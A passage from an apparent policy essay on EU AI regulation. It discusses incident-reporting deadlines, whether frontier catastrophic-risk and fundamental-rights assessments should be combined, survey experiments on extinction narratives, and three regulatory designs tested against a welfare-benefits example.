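The reporting period starts when the laboratory learns that its model was involved or reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. While the incident continues, the laboratory must send an update at least every four weeks. Within 60 days of resolving the incident, it must submit a final report that analyses the root cause.

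A single death or infringement is enough to require a report. The Code allows a laboratory to decide before release that discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model, but the laboratory could still have to report a case of unlawful discrimination afterwards. Such reports are useful because enough of them would make the original decision hard to defend.

The deadlines seem to reflect how fast each kind of harm can spread, since laboratories get twice as long to report a death as a security breach. This makes sense for a cyberattack, which can reach thousands of companies in a day, but it makes less sense to give every infringement of rights the longest deadline. Suppose a benefits agency uses a tool built on a frontier model, and the tool wrongly stops payments to 60 more people each day. If the agency doesn't turn it off first, another 900 people will lose their payments before the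 laboratory's report is due.

Article 73 of the AI Act, which covers high-risk systems, handles this better because it shortens the same general 15-day limit to two days for a "widespread infringement" (roughly, one that harms people's collective interests in several EU countries). The Code could adopt a similar rule for infringements that affect many people or are still going on.

For harm to rights, reports from outside the laboratory will matter more than a shorter deadline, which won't help if the laboratory never hears about the problem. Power companies notice when the grid fails, but a claimant who loses her benefits may not know that AI was involved, let alone whose model it was. The Code asks laboratories to check sources such as news reports, social media and incident databases, and to make it easy for users and other companies to report incidents.

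### What the two assessments could share

Some of the evidence for the two assessments overlaps. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo et al., 2025) proposes assessing risks to rights by examining the situations in which people might use a system, from general ones such as policing to specific ones such as face recognition. It argues that the situations relevant to a systemic-risk model include all those relevant to high-risk systems. If so, a laboratory that has examined its model thoroughly has already done part of the assessment needed by a welfare agency that uses it.

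The laboratory has done only part of the fundamental-rights assessment. It can find out that its model makes more mistakes in Romanian than in English, but it can't know that the agency's Romanian-speaking claimants mostly apply for disability benefits, or that an appeal takes eight months. The agency has to supply those facts.

A single enforcement body could also see patterns across many uses of one model, and it would need only one team that can test frontier models. People with that skill are scarce, and the EU's 27 member states are unlikely to find enough of them for a team each.

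The main argument against combining the two assessments also concerns expertise. A discrimination lawyer may not spot a badly designed virology test, and someone who can may know nothing about indirect discrimination. One body can employ both kinds of expert, but its director will probably come from one field or the other.

The methods also rest on assumptions. Ziosi and colleagues base much of their review of frontier risk management on a safety standard that defines risk as the probability and severity of harm to people. They chose it because it suits settings where the main aim is to protect life and physical integrity. They count biased outputs among AI's risks, but a standard suited to that aim gives little guidance on how to assess an unfair refusal.

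Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit, in a 2025 article in the *Common Market Law Review*, share Mantelero's view that product safety law is a poor fit for protecting rights. Product safety law depends on technical standards that a manufacturer can meet before selling anything. Engineers can agree on how hot a kettle handle may get, but an engineering committee cannot say what rate of wrongful accusations is acceptable. If a committee sets a rate anyway, companies may come to treat wrongful accusations within it as permitted.

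In a 2022 article in *Regulation & Governance*, Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave discuss a related tension in EU data protection law, which makes some of an organisation's duties depend on how much risk it creates for people's rights. Regulators in other fields use risk to set priorities, and they accept that they won't prevent all harm. But a right belongs to everyone, including the person whose case is at the bottom of the regulator's list. Risk is a sensible way for a regulator with 50 inspectors to decide which system to look at first, but a poor way to decide whether someone who has suffered discrimination gets a remedy.

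### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Many critics of catastrophe-based regulation also fear that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms happening now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with short summaries, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how likely or serious various outcomes would be.

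The headlines about extinction led people to rate AI as more capable of causing it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. But they did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms, by 0.18 points.

Only the second experiment showed any sign of distraction. The headlines lowered ratings of the impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses (*p* = 0.051). In the third and largest experiment, with 4,800 people, ratings rose by 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. Its figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval of very roughly −0.2 to 0.4, so it gives little support to a drop as large as the one in the second experiment.

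This is good evidence that ordinary people can worry about both kinds of risk, but much weaker evidence about governments. Participants read a few headlines once and could raise one rating without lowering another, whereas a regulator that hires a biologist may have to do without a lawyer. Institutions do make choices that the participants didn't have to make. The British institute dropped bias when it narrowed its remit, and the Code's drafters dropped discrimination from the compulsory list. Neither case proves that fear of catastrophe was the cause, since the British government had political reasons and the drafters had legal ones.

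Covering both kinds of harm in one law may even help people who worry mainly about catastrophe. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, raise public concern about AI more than messages about extinction do. Several of them work for groups that want the public more involved in AI policy, so they have a stake in finding messages that work. If they are right, though, a combined law should be easier to pass than one that covers only disasters.

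### Three designs for a welfare system

The benefits agency example is a useful test for a joint process. Suppose the agency's tool handles 1,000 claims a day from people who write in a second language and wrongly stops 60 of their payments, or 6 percent, compared with 1 percent of other people's. The underlying model is also capable enough in biology to help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, but good filters block such requests.

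The simplest design would give the system one combined score. Suppose it scores 90 out of 100 for protection against catastrophe and 40 for rights, and the pass mark is 70. The average is 65, so it fails. If the agency encrypts its files better and the rights score rises to 50, the average becomes 70 and the system passes, although it still stops the same people's payments. A system with hardly any biological filters could also pass, with 40 for catastrophe and 100 for rights. Averaging different rights has the same problem, but it is worse here because careful handling of benefit claims could offset the risk of a pandemic. It is also unclear what the score would apply to, since a laboratory with 500 customers would need 500 scores for its model.

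A better design would keep one file but apply two separate tests. The laboratory would complete the part on catastrophic risk, and failing it would block the model's release. The agency would complete the part on rights, and failing it would block the use of the model for benefit claims. Both parts could draw on the same evidence, such as the model's error rates in each language, recent changes to it and incident reports. In the example, the laboratory could release the model and others could use it, but the agency couldn't use it until the agency had fixed the language problem.

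Separate tests would also block some acceptable systems. If each test wrongly blocks 10 percent of acceptable systems, and the mistakes are independent, two tests will block 19 percent of them. If systems had to pass a separate test for each of four rights, plus the catastrophic-risk test, the five tests would block 41 percent. A quick second review of borderline cases would reduce this but take some time.

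The two tests could also make opposite demands. The laboratory might insist on storing every conversation for 30 days to catch attackers, while the rights test might forbid it to keep claimants' medical details for that long. A shared file would show this conflict, which a combined score would hide. Article 35 of the DSA already tells platforms to consider how their safeguards affect rights, but ECNL found no rigorous analysis of this in the reports it read. The proportionality test can help because it requires both sides to look for a milder measure, such as monitoring that leaves the data with the agency. If there isn't one, the agency can go back to having caseworkers read the claims, though a hospital that had come to depend on a model would find it much harder to stop using it.

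The third possibility is separate regulators who share evidence, which is close to what the EU has now. The AI Office supervises the model, and a national authority supervises the agency's use of it. Each can hire the experts it needs, and a government that narrows one regulator's remit doesn't automatically weaken the other.

The process is weakest where authorities have to share information and responsibility. The national authority might notice the 6 percent error rate but not know whether the fault lies in the model or in the agency's instructions to it. Under Article 75 of the AI Act, an authority that can't get the information it needs about a model may ask the AI Office, which has up to 30 days to supply it. In that time, another 1,800 people could lose their payments. Authorities in other countries might be investigating the same fault without knowing about each other. The AI Office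 and the national authorities might also each assume that the other was responsible, the Office because the fault involves discrimination and the authorities because it involves the model.

The shared file handles the welfare case best, provided that different officials run the two tests. If the same office had to approve both, the staff who checked rights would be under pressure not to delay a release that their colleagues had already cleared. National authorities should also automatically get the laboratory's evidence on error rates, though not the details of the biological tests. The EU could do much of this with the institutions it already has. The biggest change would be to the FRIA, because Article 27 doesn't oblige an agency to abandon a system when its own assessment turns out badly.
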